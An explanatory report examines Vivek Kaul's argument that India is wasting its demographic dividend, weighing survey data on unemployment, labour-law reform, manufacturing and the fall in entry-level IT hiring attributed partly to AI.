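# Vivek Kaul on AI, India's demographic dividend and the shortage of good jobs

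## What is India's demographic dividend, and why does Vivek Kaul say it is being wasted?

Vivek Kaul is an Indian economic commentator who has argued since at least 2017 that India creates too few good jobs for its young people, and who in 2026 extended the argument to artificial intelligence (AI). He grew up in Ranchi, in eastern India, and took an MBA in Pune before turning to journalism, according to the Bangalore Literature Festival's profile *Vivek Kaul*. The biography on his website lists senior posts at the newspapers *Daily News and Analysis* and *The Economic Times*, and columns for *Mint*, the BBC and the news site Newslaundry. It also lists five books: the *Easy Money* trilogy on the history of money and banking, *India's Big Government*, and *Bad Money*, on the bad loans of Indian banks. He writes for general readers and takes most of his numbers from surveys by others, so his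 argument depends on how accurate those surveys are and how well he interprets them.

### The dividend and its condition

A demographic dividend is the extra growth a country can gain while its working-age population is large relative to its children and elderly, provided working-age people find jobs. The economist David Bloom and his co-authors coined the term in a 2003 book, according to Data For India's *Is India's demographic dividend over?*. Kaul (2026) explains in *Gen Z is protesting. Here is the economics behind the rage* that this growth comes about in two ways. Young people who find jobs earn and spend, and their spending creates jobs for others. Each worker also supports fewer dependants, so households save more of their income, and those savings pay for factories, infrastructure and education.

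Both routes require young adults to earn a wage, and those who don't are still dependants. The opportunity also lasts only a few decades. India's median age has risen from just over 22 in 2005 to just over 29 now.

Few people dispute that India's demographic dividend depends on productive jobs, but they disagree about whether India is creating enough of them. Jadhav (2026) calls the payoff "far from guaranteed" in *India's Demographic Dividend Is a Test of Governance*, and two World Bank officials say in the bank's *To Achieve India's Bold Vision for the Future* that it depends on productive jobs in the private sector.

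### The case Kaul made in 2017 and 2018

In *The Budget Fails India's Demographic Dividend*, Kaul (2017) cited estimates that a million Indians join the workforce every month, and wrote that the dividend works "if and only if" they find jobs. Official unemployment in 2015-16 was only 5%, but the government's survey classed anyone who had worked 183 days in the year as employed, even if they had no work for the rest of it. Among people who were available for work in all twelve months, only 60.6% had found it in all twelve. Most of the gap between the remaining 39.4% and the official 5% is presumably people who had some work but wanted more. Kaul concluded that India's problem was underemployment rather than unemployment.

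That figure is good evidence of slack in the economy, but weaker evidence about the young, because it isn't specific to them. More than two in five Indian workers farm, so some of the idle months are due to the farming calendar. Kaul complained that the budget did little to create jobs. He said it left state-owned banks too burdened with bad loans to lend to industry, and didn't change the labour laws that he blames for keeping clothing factories small.

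A year later, in *India's Demographic Dividend is Collapsing*, Kaul (2018) described the competition for government jobs. Indian Railways had received 1.5 crore (15 million) applications for 90,000 vacancies, about 167 for each, before the closing date. In the state of Madhya Pradesh, 2.81 lakh (281,000) people, including engineers, law graduates and MBAs, applied for 738 posts as peons, the office attendants near the bottom of the government pay scale. In Rajasthan, 12,453 people reached the interview stage for 18 such posts.

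In the same column, Kaul explained where the million a month comes from. Nearly two million Indians pass the age of 14 each month. Some go on studying, most of the women do not look for a job, and older workers retire. After allowing for this, Kaul arrived at nearly a million a month, or 1.2 crore (12 million) a year. He compared that with an estimate from the Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy (CMIE), a private research firm that surveys households, that India created two million jobs in 2017 while 11.5 million people joined the labour force. In the government's survey, unemployment among graduates aged 18 to 29 was 18.4%.

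The queues for government jobs are the most vivid of these numbers but the weakest measure of joblessness. A government post offers security and often better pay than private work, so people who already have jobs apply too, and one person can apply for many posts. The New Statesman cites a survey in which 65% of young Indian adults listed a government job as a top priority and only 7% wanted one in the private sector. Many people would therefore apply even at full employment. But full employment would not easily explain why engineers apply to be peons, because an engineer with a decent private job has little reason to do so. Nigam (2026), in *Why India’s youth compete fiercely for government jobs*, argues that education has expanded faster than the supply of secure and productive work.

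The 18.4% figure is firmer, since it comes from a survey and rests on a lenient definition of employment, although some graduates are jobless because their families can afford to let them wait for something better. The CMIE estimate of two jobs for every eleven or twelve entrants covers a single, unusual year, so it should not be projected over a decade. The government had withdrawn most of the country's banknotes in November 2016 and introduced a new sales tax in July 2017, and Kaul later blamed both for job losses in small firms.

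### How the argument changed

By March 2021 Kaul had turned to people who had stopped looking for work. *Women Are Bearing the Brunt of India's Unemployment Problem* and a companion column use five years of CMIE data. Between May 2016 and February 2021, the population aged 15 and over grew from 94.58 crore to 105.8 crore, while the labour force (people working or actively looking for work) fell from 45.84 crore to 42.85 crore. The decline was entirely among women, whose labour force shrank by 37% from January 2016, while the male labour force grew slightly.

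Kaul uses an example to show how the unemployment rate can fall when people stop looking for work. Of 200 adults, 100 are in the labour force and ten of those are unemployed, a rate of 10%. If four of the ten give up looking, the labour force shrinks to 96 and only six people count as unemployed, so the rate falls to 6.25% even though ten people still have no job. Even with such people left out, the unemployment rate among people aged 20 to 29 was 25.68% in February 2021.

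These numbers are hard to reconcile with the earlier columns. If a net million people a month had been joining the workforce, it would have grown by about 57 million over the period, but by CMIE's count it shrank by 30 million. The million a month may be better understood as the number who would join if they thought they could find work.

Kaul wrote his July 2026 essay while young Indians were protesting in the streets over leaked examination papers, and in it he shifts his emphasis again, this time to the quality of work. Most Indians cannot afford to be unemployed, Kaul argues, so those who fail to find a salaried job drive a cab, deliver food or help on the family farm, and statisticians count them as employed. Others spend years preparing for government examinations and are counted as students. He cites *State of Working India 2026*, a report from Azim Premji University, which found that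 India added about 83 million jobs between 2021-22 and 2023-24. Nearly 40 million of them were in agriculture, where many families already have more workers than the land needs.

Applicants still far outnumber jobs. Nearly 9.5 lakh people applied for 7,500 police constable posts in Madhya Pradesh, and 52,000 of them had postgraduate degrees, though the job requires ten years of schooling. The essay mentions AI only once, in a joke about millennials persuading themselves that it will not make them irrelevant. The link between AI and the lost dividend comes from reading this essay alongside the others Kaul published that year.

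### The official figures

Official unemployment has meanwhile fallen. The National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey Annual Report, 2025* (2026) reports a rate of 3.1% for 2025, and 9.9% for people aged 15 to 29. These annual figures use "usual status", which counts anyone with at least 30 days of side work in the previous 365 days as a worker. This is even looser than the 183-day rule Kaul objected to in 2017.

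The office's monthly figures, which cover only the previous seven days, are less encouraging. Unemployment was 4.9% in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *India’s October Jobless Rate Falls to 4.9%, Below Poll Forecast* (2026). IANS's *India registers improvement in employment in Oct, rural areas lead* (2026) gives the shares of adults in the labour force and in work that month. Youth unemployment was 16.2% in June, according to Roy Chowdhury's *India’s Angry Young Generation Has An Employment Problem* (2026), and rose slightly in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Unemployment rate among 15-29 age group sees marginal rise in July* (2026).

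| Measure | 2025, over the past year | 2026, over the past week |
|---|---|---|
| In the labour force, age 15 and over | 59.3% | 55.7% (October) |
| In work, age 15 and over | 57.4% | 53.0% (October) |
| Unemployed, share of the labour force | 3.1% | 4.9% (October) |
| Unemployed, age 15 to 29 | 9.9% | 16.2% (June) |

Most of the gap between the columns probably comes from the definitions. A graduate who drove a taxi for six weeks in the spring and is now looking for work counts as employed on the annual measure and unemployed on the monthly one. Neither rate covers people who are out of work and not looking for it. The National Statistics Office estimates that a quarter of Indians aged 15 to 29 are not in work, education or training.

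India needs nearly 8 million jobs a year outside farming until 2030, according to a government Economic Survey estimate quoted in *India at Work* (Gulati, Mahajan and Sharma, 2025). V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's Chief Economic Adviser, also gives a figure of nearly 8 million a year, over the 10 to 15 years that he expects the dividend to last, according to The Hans India's *AI shift poses new risks as India faces massive job crunch*.

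Kaul's 12 million covers everyone who joins the workforce, whether they end up in an office or on the family farm. The government's economists counted non-farm jobs, including those needed for people who leave agriculture, so their figure does not correct his.

Still, 12 million looks too high for recent years. In the 2026 essay, Kaul cites the National Council of Applied Economic Research, a Delhi institute, as finding that the working-age population grew by nearly 90 million between 2017-18 and 2023-24. That is about 15 million people a year. With 59.3% of adults in the labour force, it implies roughly 9 million new workers a year.

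The same calculation weakens Kaul's claim, which follows the institute's, that India has a gap of about five million jobs a year. The economy added around 60 million jobs in those six years, 30 million fewer than the increase in working-age people. But two in five adults are not in the labour force. At today's participation rate, 90 million more adults means about 53 million more workers, and 60 million jobs would cover them. The totals are also shaky, because the 83 million jobs Kaul cites for the last two of those years alone are hard to reconcile with 60 million for all six. If India is wasting its dividend, the evidence has to be in the kind of jobs it added.

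### Are the new jobs good ones?

The government's answer to critics like Kaul is that more Indians are working. According to Open Magazine's *Youth Unemployment Falls to 9.9%* (2026), youth unemployment fell from 10.9% in 2022 to 9.9% in 2025 and the share of 15- to 29-year-olds in work rose to 41.4%, which ministers attribute to their manufacturing, start-up and training schemes. Workforce participation has risen by 10.5 percentage points since 2017, as Gulati and colleagues acknowledge. The labour minister concluded from such data that the labour market was thriving. Ghatak, Jha and Singh (2025), in *Hiding in labour data, a tale of economic distress*, accepted the data but disagreed with the minister, arguing that more than half the workforce is in low-productivity activities and that earnings have not risen significantly.

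The two sides differ widely on women's work. The official participation rate for women was 40.0% in 2025, against the 9.4% that Kaul took from CMIE for February 2021. The four years between the figures cannot explain so large a gap. Kaul cites a Goldman Sachs researcher who suggests that the official statistics may include women who help in a household business without pay. In 2025, 64.2% of the women the National Statistics Office counted as workers were self-employed. They earned an average of 6,374 rupees a month, about a third of what salaried women earned.

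The newest data, though, go somewhat against Kaul's 2026 claim that India was moving away from salaried jobs and towards self-employment. The self-employed share of workers fell from 58.2% in 2023 to 56.2% in 2025, and the salaried share rose from 22.4% to 23.6% in 2025. Agriculture's share also fell, from 44.8% to 43.0%, but this only brought it back to about its 2018-19 level. The statistics office redesigned its sample in 2025 and warns that the new figures may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones, so it is too early to say that the trend has reversed.

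Wage data support Kaul's argument, at least for educated workers. Gulati and colleagues calculate that the real daily wages of casual labourers rose by 23.2% between 2017 and 2023, while those of salaried workers, who hold the kind of jobs graduates study for, fell by 1.6%. Kaul reports that about five million graduates a year entered the labour market between 2004-05 and 2023, and about 2.8 million a year found work. Close to 40% of graduates under 25 are unemployed, compared with around 20% of those aged 25 to 29. Kaul attributes the drop to people running out of permitted attempts at the government examinations and taking whatever private job they can get. If so, some graduates are unemployed only temporarily, while they wait for a government job. But they seldom get the job they were waiting for. About half of unemployed graduates find some work within a year, and 6.7% find a permanent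 salaried post.

Employers also complain that they cannot find skilled people. Kaul accepts that this is part of the problem, noting that only 4% of workers have formal vocational training. *Technology and Skill Development for Youth Employment* (Chauhan, Vikram and Gupta, 2025), a brief on a conference session in Delhi, records a blunter view, that India has "a jobs and productivity problem" and no skills problem. On this view, people learn most of their skills at work, so a graduate whom nobody hires has no way to acquire them.

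## Why have factories and services not created enough good jobs?

Most countries that grew rich moved workers from farms into factories before moving them into offices. A clothing or shoe factory can hire people who left school early and pay them more than they would earn on a family plot. *Radhicka Kapoor on Labor-Intensive Manufacturing in India* (Roy and Kapoor, 2023) explains that India largely skipped the factory stage and went from agriculture to services. Neither sector creates enough productive jobs for people with the least schooling.

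Manufacturing employs only about one Indian worker in eight. *Deregulation of Labour Laws and the Jobs Promise* (Mahajan, 2025) puts its share of the workforce at about 13% for the last three decades. *Sectoral Divergence in Indian Manufacturing* (Mehrotra and Chauhan, 2026) puts it at around 11.5% between 2017-18 and 2023-24, down from a peak of 12.8%. The National Statistics Office reports a rise from 11.6% in 2024 to 12.1% in 2025, but it changed its sample, so the small gain is uncertain.

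### Kaul's diagnosis

In his 2017 column on the budget, Kaul blamed the shortage of good jobs on small firms and weak banks. He argued that clothing can generate close to 24 jobs for every lakh (100,000) rupees invested, and that rapid export growth in clothing and leather goods could create nearly half a million jobs a year. Indian firms miss this opportunity because they are too small to match the costs of rivals in China, Bangladesh and Vietnam. He proposed simplifying labour laws so that they could grow. Firms also need loans to expand, but bad debts at state-owned banks made loans hard to get.

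Kaul took the clothing figures from *Clothes and Shoes*, a chapter of the government's Economic Survey for 2016-17. The figure of 24 jobs per lakh (100,000 rupees) invested is misleading if read as the cost of creating a job. It implies about 4,200 rupees per job, which was less than a month's minimum wage in any of the twelve states the chapter lists. *Clothes and Shoes* divides the total number of people working in the industry by a single year's investment. It also seems to take the number of workers from a household survey, which includes tailors working at home, and the investment from a survey of registered factories. The ranking of industries, which by the same method puts clothing far above car-making (0.3 jobs per lakh) and steel (0.1), is more believable than the ratio.

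Half a million jobs a year would be a large gain for the clothing and leather industries, but it is about a sixteenth of the nearly 8 million non-farm jobs that the government says India needs each year.

The banking argument fits the years just before 2017 better than the longer record. Kaul reports, without giving a source, that industry's share of bank loans fell from 58.7% in 2009-10 to 13.4% in 2015-16. A share of all outstanding loans is unlikely to fall that fast, so these are probably shares of each year's new lending. The banks certainly needed a lot of capital. Kaul cites an estimate of 9.97 lakh crore rupees (about 10 trillion), of which the budget provided about 1%. But manufacturing's share of jobs was already flat when banks were lending freely to industry, so bad loans cannot be the main reason for three decades of stagnation.

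The argument about firm size has better support. About 78% of Indian clothing and leather firms employ fewer than 50 people, compared with about 15% in China. *Clothes and Shoes* also compares India with its rivals on wages, transport and tariffs, using figures from 2013 to 2016.

| | India | Bangladesh | Vietnam | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly minimum wage, semi-skilled (US$) | 81–119 | 80–120 | 180–250 | 250–300 |
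| Road transport (US$ per km) | 7.0 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 2.4–2.5 |
| Days from port to the US east coast | 21–28 | 21 | 14 | 14 |
| EU tariff on clothing | 9.1% | 0% | 9.2% | 11.4% |
| Yearly growth of clothing exports in the 20 years after economic take-off | 12.7% | 27.9% | 17.8% | 18.6% |

India's wages were as low as Bangladesh's and far below those of its other two rivals, so wages were not the obstacle. Vietnam paid as much as India for road transport and faced almost the same European tariff, yet its exports grew faster. Of the handicaps described in the chapter, only the small size of its firms puts India behind all three rivals, which supports Kaul's account. It is harder to establish whether labour laws keep the firms small.

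### Do labour laws keep factories small?

Until November 2025, national law required a factory with 100 or more workers to get government permission before laying anyone off. An owner with 99 workers who hired one more lost the freedom to cut staff without permission. Owners could avoid the rule by staying small, splitting the firm, hiring through contractors or buying machines instead.

*Pathways to Jobs* (Afridi, Chandna and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on these rules, and the findings conflict. Two of the studies support Kaul. One found that employment fell by 27% in factories with 100 to 300 workers after a 1982 amendment tightened their layoff rules. The other found that after rich countries ended their import quotas on clothing and textiles in 2005, jobs and wages in those industries rose in Indian states with flexible labour laws.

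The evidence that loosening the rules creates jobs is weaker. After Rajasthan relaxed its law in 2014, one study found no measurable effect on manufacturing employment, because firms mostly replaced permanent workers with contract workers. Another found that employment in existing plants fell by about 3%, because owners used their new freedom to cut staff. Mahajan's own research is more favourable. It found that in states that raised their thresholds and decriminalised minor offences over the last decade, plant employment and output rose by 5% relative to other states.

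Even by that estimate, the gain would be modest. Registered factories employed 18.9 million people in 2023-24, so a 5% rise in every state would be a one-time gain of just under a million jobs. Studies of existing plants may miss factories that nobody built because of the rules, so the full harm from the old laws could be greater.

The sizes of Indian factories also suggest that the 100-worker rule is only part of the problem. About 65% of registered factories have fewer than 50 workers, and another 12% have between 50 and 99. The rule can't easily explain why a factory stops growing at 30 workers, but rules that start lower might. Rajagopalan (2024) argues that regulations that typically start at ten workers raise labour costs too early in a firm's growth. She would prefer to repeal most of India's labour laws, while Kaul asked only for simpler ones.

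### The Labour Codes

The government has now done much of what Kaul asked for. On 21 November 2025 it brought into force four Labour Codes, which replace 29 national laws on wages, industrial relations, social security and workplace safety. Parliament had passed them in 2019 and 2020. The main changes that affect hiring are:

- Factories need permission for layoffs or closure only from 300 workers, up from 100.
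- Factory safety rules start at 20 workers in plants that use power, up from 10, and at 40 in plants that don't, up from 20.
- Employers can hire on fixed-term contracts but must give these workers the same wages and benefits as permanent staff.
- Firms file far fewer forms and returns, and fines replace prosecution for minor offences.

Some provisions raise the cost of labour instead. The Codes extend minimum wages to all workers and count at least half of an employee's pay as wages when setting social security contributions. Employers must still pay twice the normal rate for overtime, whereas most countries require one and a half times, according to Mahajan.

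Critics think the Codes will make jobs less secure. In *Impact of India's New Labour Codes on Workers*, Mehrotra and Sarkar (2025) argue that the higher layoff threshold encourages firms to avoid permanent employees. In *New Labour Codes Put Capital's Priorities First*, Sood (2026) objects that the Codes leave workers' interests to the discretion of employers and the state. The old laws did not prevent insecure work either, as contract workers rose from 34% of the formal manufacturing workforce in 2010-11 to 40.2% in 2021-22.

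It is too early to measure any effect on hiring. The central government issued its final rules only in May 2026, according to Business Standard's *India's labour Codes at one* (2026), and states must issue their own. Hindustan Times' *One year since labour reforms introduced, only 3 states notify, enforce rules* (2026) reports that only three states had notified and enforced their rules a year after the Codes took effect. About 15 states had raised the layoff threshold before 2025, so Mahajan expects that change to make little difference in most of the country.

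Enterprises with more than 20 workers employed 13.7% of the workforce in 2025, up from 10.8% in 2024, according to a State Bank of India report covered in Open Magazine's *Manufacturing Push, Decline In Farm Jobs, Reshape India's Workforce*. The Codes cannot explain that rise, because they were in force for only the last six weeks of 2025.

### Other explanations

The government economists whose figures Kaul used blamed labour laws, but also slow and costly transport, foreign tariffs, and Indian taxes and import duties that favour cotton while world demand is moving towards man-made fibres. They estimated that a trade agreement with the European Union would add about 105,000 jobs a year in clothing, leather goods and footwear. India has since reached such an agreement, so tariffs should become a weaker explanation if the estimate was right.

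Mahajan thinks labour laws did serious damage but calls them "only one among several constraints". The others she lists include power, skilled labour, contract enforcement and delays in getting land. Poor schooling explains the shortage of skilled factory and office jobs more convincingly than the shortage of clothing jobs, which require little schooling. Gulati and colleagues add that companies run several small plants in different states because large plots are hard to buy. They also note that industrial policy has favoured industries that need a lot of capital, such as chip-making.

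Cheap machinery is another possible cause. When India cut import tariffs after its economic reforms, the price of capital goods fell sharply while wages rose, so firms had good reason to buy machines instead of hiring. Labour's share of the value added in organised manufacturing fell from 28.5% in 1980-81 to 11% in 2012-13. Strict labour laws would also encourage firms to choose machines over workers, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

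The economist Dani Rodrik offers a more pessimistic explanation, which would apply even if India had better laws. He uses the term "premature deindustrialisation" for countries becoming service economies without having properly industrialised. In a VoxEU article, he compares manufacturing's share of jobs across 42 countries, after allowing for differences in population and income. The share fell both in countries that mainly export manufactured goods and in those that don't, but since 2000 the fall has been about three percentage points larger in the second group. Rodrik attributes this mainly to trade. Poorer countries that opened their markets began importing goods they had once made, and falling world prices hurt the factories that remained.

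This fits India's low peak of 12.8%, but India may still have had an alternative. Rodrik finds that a small group of Asian countries and manufacturing exporters escaped the trend, and Bangladesh and Vietnam were winning clothing orders away from China while India was not.

According to Mehrotra and Chauhan, registered factories added 4.1 million jobs between 2015-16 and 2022-23, while unregistered workshops, most of them family businesses, lost 5.4 million. Most labour laws barely apply to businesses that small, so these losses have another cause. Like Kaul, Mehrotra and Chauhan blame the withdrawal of banknotes and the new sales tax, and they add the pandemic. The workshops regained 3.1 million jobs in 2023-24 but still employed fewer people than in 2015-16.

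The clothing industry created about 1.6 million jobs over those seven years, but only 240,000 of them, or roughly 34,000 a year, were in registered factories. The rest were in workshops that Kaul considers too small to compete abroad.

### Are machines closing the factory route?

Capital per worker in Indian manufacturing was rising long before the current wave of robots. Gulati and colleagues cite central bank figures in which it more than tripled between 1981-93 and 2003-17. Mehrotra and Chauhan name automation as one reason for the rise. The Core's *AI Comes For White Collar Jobs, Robots For Blue Collar Jobs* describes robots in Indian car plants doing work that people did a few years ago, and predicts that robots will spread to packing and sorting. But it gives no count of robots in India, and its figures on warehouse automation come from Amazon's operations.

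Registered factories added about a million jobs in 2023-24, an increase of nearly 6%, so automation had not stopped them from hiring. But because of automation, each rupee invested employs fewer people than it once did. A factory boom now would probably create fewer jobs than the earlier ones in East Asia.

### Growth led by services

Output in services has grown much faster than employment. According to Gulati and colleagues, services' share of India's output rose from 38% in 1980-81 to 50% in 2023-24, but the sector employs only 32% of workers. Agriculture employs about 40% of workers and produces 16% of output. Kaul does not discuss this imbalance in his 2017 column, though it is central to other economists' accounts.

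Software and other business services, which sell to clients abroad, drive growth but employ relatively few workers, most of them educated. More people work in shops, hotels and restaurants, which employ 12.9% of all Indian workers, and in transport, storage and communications, which employ another 5.8%. Many of these workers run their own tiny businesses or help in a relative's. A farm labourer can easily move into this work, but often for little more pay.

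Economists disagree about what India should do next. Some, including Shoumitro Chatterjee and Arvind Subramanian, think it can still build a large clothing and footwear industry. The Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, sees more potential in finance, online retail and health technology, partly because factories need fewer workers than before. Barry Eichengreen and Poonam Gupta think manufacturing and services support each other. The case for services depends heavily on education, but the government's Economic Survey for 2024-25 reports that half of India's graduates lack advanced or specialised skills and work in jobs below their qualifications.

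IT services have created good jobs, but only for a small share of India's workers. The technology industry employed about 5.95 million people in the financial year 2025-26, according to figures from its trade association, Nasscom, in Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26*. That is about 1% of India's 616 million workers and about 4% of those with a regular salary, who make up less than a quarter of the workforce.

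Its share of the jobs that graduates wanted was presumably larger still, because it hired in bulk straight from colleges. It also earned most of its revenue abroad ($246 billion out of $315 billion, according to Business Standard), so it could grow without waiting for Indian customers to become richer. Its employees spent their salaries in India on flats, school fees, restaurants and domestic help, which supported jobs for people with much less education. Kaul's account of the demographic dividend relies on this chain of earning and spending. But the industry was never large enough to produce that dividend alone. It added a net 135,000 jobs in 2025-26, while about five million graduates enter the Indian labour market each year.

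## How does AI threaten the first jobs of educated young Indians?

IT services never employed more than a small share of Indians, but they gave engineering graduates an unusually dependable start to their careers. In *AI Doesn't Take Toilet Breaks, It Doesn't Spend Money Either*, Kaul (2026) argues that AI has broken a formula that worked from the mid-1990s into the early 2020s. Students went to an average or good engineering college, IT companies hired them there in bulk, and a comfortable life followed.

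According to Business Today's *How India's IT sector is facing up to the AI threat*, IT companies made money by winning contracts in the United States or Europe, moving the work to India, adding people and billing for more hours. Growth therefore required more staff, and freshers (new graduates in their first job) were the cheapest to add. Kaul concedes that this business model was weakening before AI. Colleges produced so many poorly trained engineers that companies could hire even the fairly good ones for very low pay.

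### Why firms need fewer juniors

Freshers usually begin with routine work, such as testing software, writing standard code or answering simple support requests. Kaul argues that AI can now do much of this work without rest or a pay rise. He has said for years that "Robots don't take toilet breaks", and he thinks this applies equally to AI.

In *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras treat a job as a bundle of tasks. AI usually takes over some of the tasks and leaves the rest, but the job can disappear when too little remains to occupy a full-time worker. The job of a call-centre agent who resets passwords and checks order statuses is close to that point. They estimate that such an agent costs an Indian firm 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including office space and idle time, compared with 4 to 9 rupees for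 a managed AI voice service. The agent therefore costs about twice as much, although elsewhere in the paper they put the ratio at four or five.

That advantage may not last. Ravindran and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 resolving a customer problem with AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. They also describe how the Swedish payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with AI, found that quality had dropped, and began recruiting people again.

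They also cite a survey of 750 personnel managers by the IT company Cognizant and the education company Pearson, according to which AI already performs 37% of entry-level tasks in India and 33% worldwide. These figures rest on managers' impressions, and a firm that gives AI 37% of a junior employee's tasks may still want that employee to do the rest.

Consultants call the resulting firm "diamond-shaped" because it has few junior employees and many in the middle. The traditional IT company was a pyramid, with many juniors at the bottom and fewer people at each level above. Kaul gives the example of a large IT company that cut entry-level recruitment by nearly 30% and raised mid-career hiring by 20%, largely to fill new AI-related roles.

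### Where will experienced staff come from?

Kaul doubts that a diamond-shaped workforce can last. Experienced staff, whether promoted or poached, were once juniors somewhere, so if every company stops training juniors, companies will eventually run out of experienced people. He quotes the writer Jamie Bartlett, who argues that people pass on unwritten practical knowledge and judgement through entry-level jobs.

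Ravindran and colleagues share the concern. They compare junior work to an apprenticeship, in which each task is worth little but the tasks together teach the judgement that senior work requires. They suggest that juniors could learn by checking and correcting AI's output instead. In a call centre, someone might start by handling the calls that AI cannot resolve, then evaluate quality, then design the AI's conversations and finally supervise operations. They say it is an open question whether companies will pay for this career path. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson also warns employers against neglecting entry-level roles, according to IMD's *Danger of the diamond* (2026).

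Even a company that foresees the problem has a reason to leave training to others, because a rival can hire an engineer away after the company has paid for a fresher's unproductive first year or two. AI adds to this old disincentive by taking over the routine work that used to cover part of a junior's cost.

### What the hiring numbers show

Kaul takes his hiring figures from other people's reports. The most striking come from staffing firms and were reported by *The Economic Times*. Technology companies hired about 380,000 freshers in the 2021-22 financial year (April to March) and about 120,000 in 2024-25, a fall of just over two-thirds. Business Today (2026) gives the same figure for 2024-25 but puts the peak at 600,000, so the size of the fall is uncertain. It also reports that companies have been making offers to students and then delaying their start dates by months.

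Intake does not seem to have fallen further since. The staffing firm Xpheno expected another 120,000 hires in 2025-26, Deccan Herald reports, against roughly 900,000 engineering graduates a year. That is little more than one hire for every eight graduates. If colleges produced about as many engineers in 2021-22, the ratio then was four in ten, even on the lower estimate of the peak.

Kaul cites figures from the newspaper *Mint* showing that the share of employees under 30 at Infosys, one of the largest IT companies, fell from 60% in 2021-22 to 51% in 2025-26. Someone hired at 22 in the boom year of 2021-22 would still be under 30, so the fall suggests that Infosys has not replaced the employees who have since turned 30. This is good evidence of slower recruitment, but either AI or a shortage of orders could have caused it.

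The only figure directly about automation comes from the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association, and the consultancy EY. They report that technology services firms have already used automation and AI to cut 20–25% of entry-level roles. Even if this is right, it explains less than half of the two-thirds fall in hiring. Cutting the 2021-22 intake by a quarter would account for 95,000 of the 260,000 lost places, and a later cut, from a lower level of hiring, would account for fewer.

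In an earlier essay, *Will AI destroy jobs?*, Kaul writes that the five largest IT companies added just 2,505 employees in 2025, after shedding nearly the same number in 2024. He gives no source, but Ravindran and colleagues cite a similarly small figure from *The Economic Times*, a net gain of 17 people at the top firms between April and December 2025.

This is a net figure, the number of people who joined minus the number who left, so it does not support Kaul's conclusion that the companies are "barely recruiting any new people". Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the five, laid off nearly 20,000 people in 2025, and the layoffs alone explain most of the weak total for the middle of the year. Before the layoffs, TCS planned to recruit more than 40,000 freshers in 2025-26 while expecting its total staff to shrink, according to Outlook Business.

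### The latest figures

Hiring has picked up since Kaul wrote. The top five IT companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). HCLTech hired 6,136 freshers in the September quarter, up from 1,056 in the previous quarter, and its workforce reached a record 230,339, according to IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026).

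The recovery is modest. Infosys had only 551 more employees at the end of September than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that the top five were heading for their smallest yearly increase in staff in a decade.

The new figures also fit the diamond badly. *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS took on 10,000 freshers. Infosys hired 8,000 over the half-year, HCLTech about 7,200 and Wipro about 1,000. That makes roughly 26,000 freshers at four companies, but total staff at all five grew by only 16,000, so the rest of the workforce must have shrunk by about 10,000.

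Neeti Sharma, who heads the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, describes the same pattern. She told Business Standard that companies are laying off more people than they replace, particularly those with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. She attributes this to AI reducing routine work. If she is right, people who do routine work are at risk at any age, and a lower-paid fresher with AI tools may be safer than an engineer who has spent a decade testing software. Half a year of evidence is too little to show that companies have abandoned the diamond, but it is a reason to doubt that they are all moving towards it.

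### How much of the fall is due to AI?

Kaul's starting year, 2021-22, was the peak of a pandemic hiring boom. Clients around the world rushed to move their business online, and Indian companies recruited in record numbers. The credit-rating agency ICRA tracks net staff additions at a sample of IT companies, and its quarterly figures add up as follows.

| Financial year | Net change in staff |
|---|---|
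| 2020-21 | +86,631 |
| 2021-22 | +348,772 |
| 2022-23 | +85,555 |
| 2023-24 | −69,167 |
| 2024-25 (first half) | +22,495 |

The timing of the fall suggests that AI was not its main cause. Net additions dropped from 124,498 in the last quarter of 2021 to 34,713 in the third quarter of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. They turned negative in the quarter of its release. The deepest cuts came in mid-2023, when few companies could have reorganised their work around such a new tool, and additions turned positive again in 2024 as the tools improved. According to Outlook Business, TCS's head of human resources gave a simpler explanation, telling a television channel that the company was still putting to use the many people it had hired in 2021-22 and 2022-23.

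Weak demand is the other obvious cause. Vasu puts the industry's revenue growth at 2–4% a year, and Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) reports that analysts still see no broad recovery. Xpheno lowered its initial estimate of 150,000 fresher hires in 2025-26 partly because of events in the American market, though it also blamed AI.

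Comparing revenue with headcount is one way to separate the two causes. Under the old model, they grew together, so if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, revenue should grow faster than headcount. Vasu thinks revenue and headcount are still growing roughly in line. But Infosys's workforce grew by about 0.2% over the year to September and HCLTech's by 1.6%, both below his range for industry revenue growth. The gap could reflect a modest AI effect, although companies can also get more from existing staff or use subcontractors, as TCS has been doing.

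Some work has also moved to employers not included in these counts. Many foreign companies now run their own offices in India, known as global capability centres, instead of hiring Indian IT companies. The investor Ramesh Damani expects the centres to make up for part of the loss of entry-level jobs, according to NDTV. Storyboard18's *The AI talent tilt* cites data from the recruitment site foundit in which the centres account for 45% of AI-related jobs. AI-related roles made up 62% of new technology job postings in September 2025, up from 42% a year earlier, and technology hiring overall rose by 5%.

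These jobs offer freshers less than the totals suggest. Foundit finds that demand is shifting towards mid-career specialists. Employers can also label an ordinary software job "AI-linked" by adding a line to the advertisement. Sharma gives a less encouraging total for 2026: IT hiring as a whole fell by 3%, while specialised roles in AI, cloud computing and security grew by about 16% a year.

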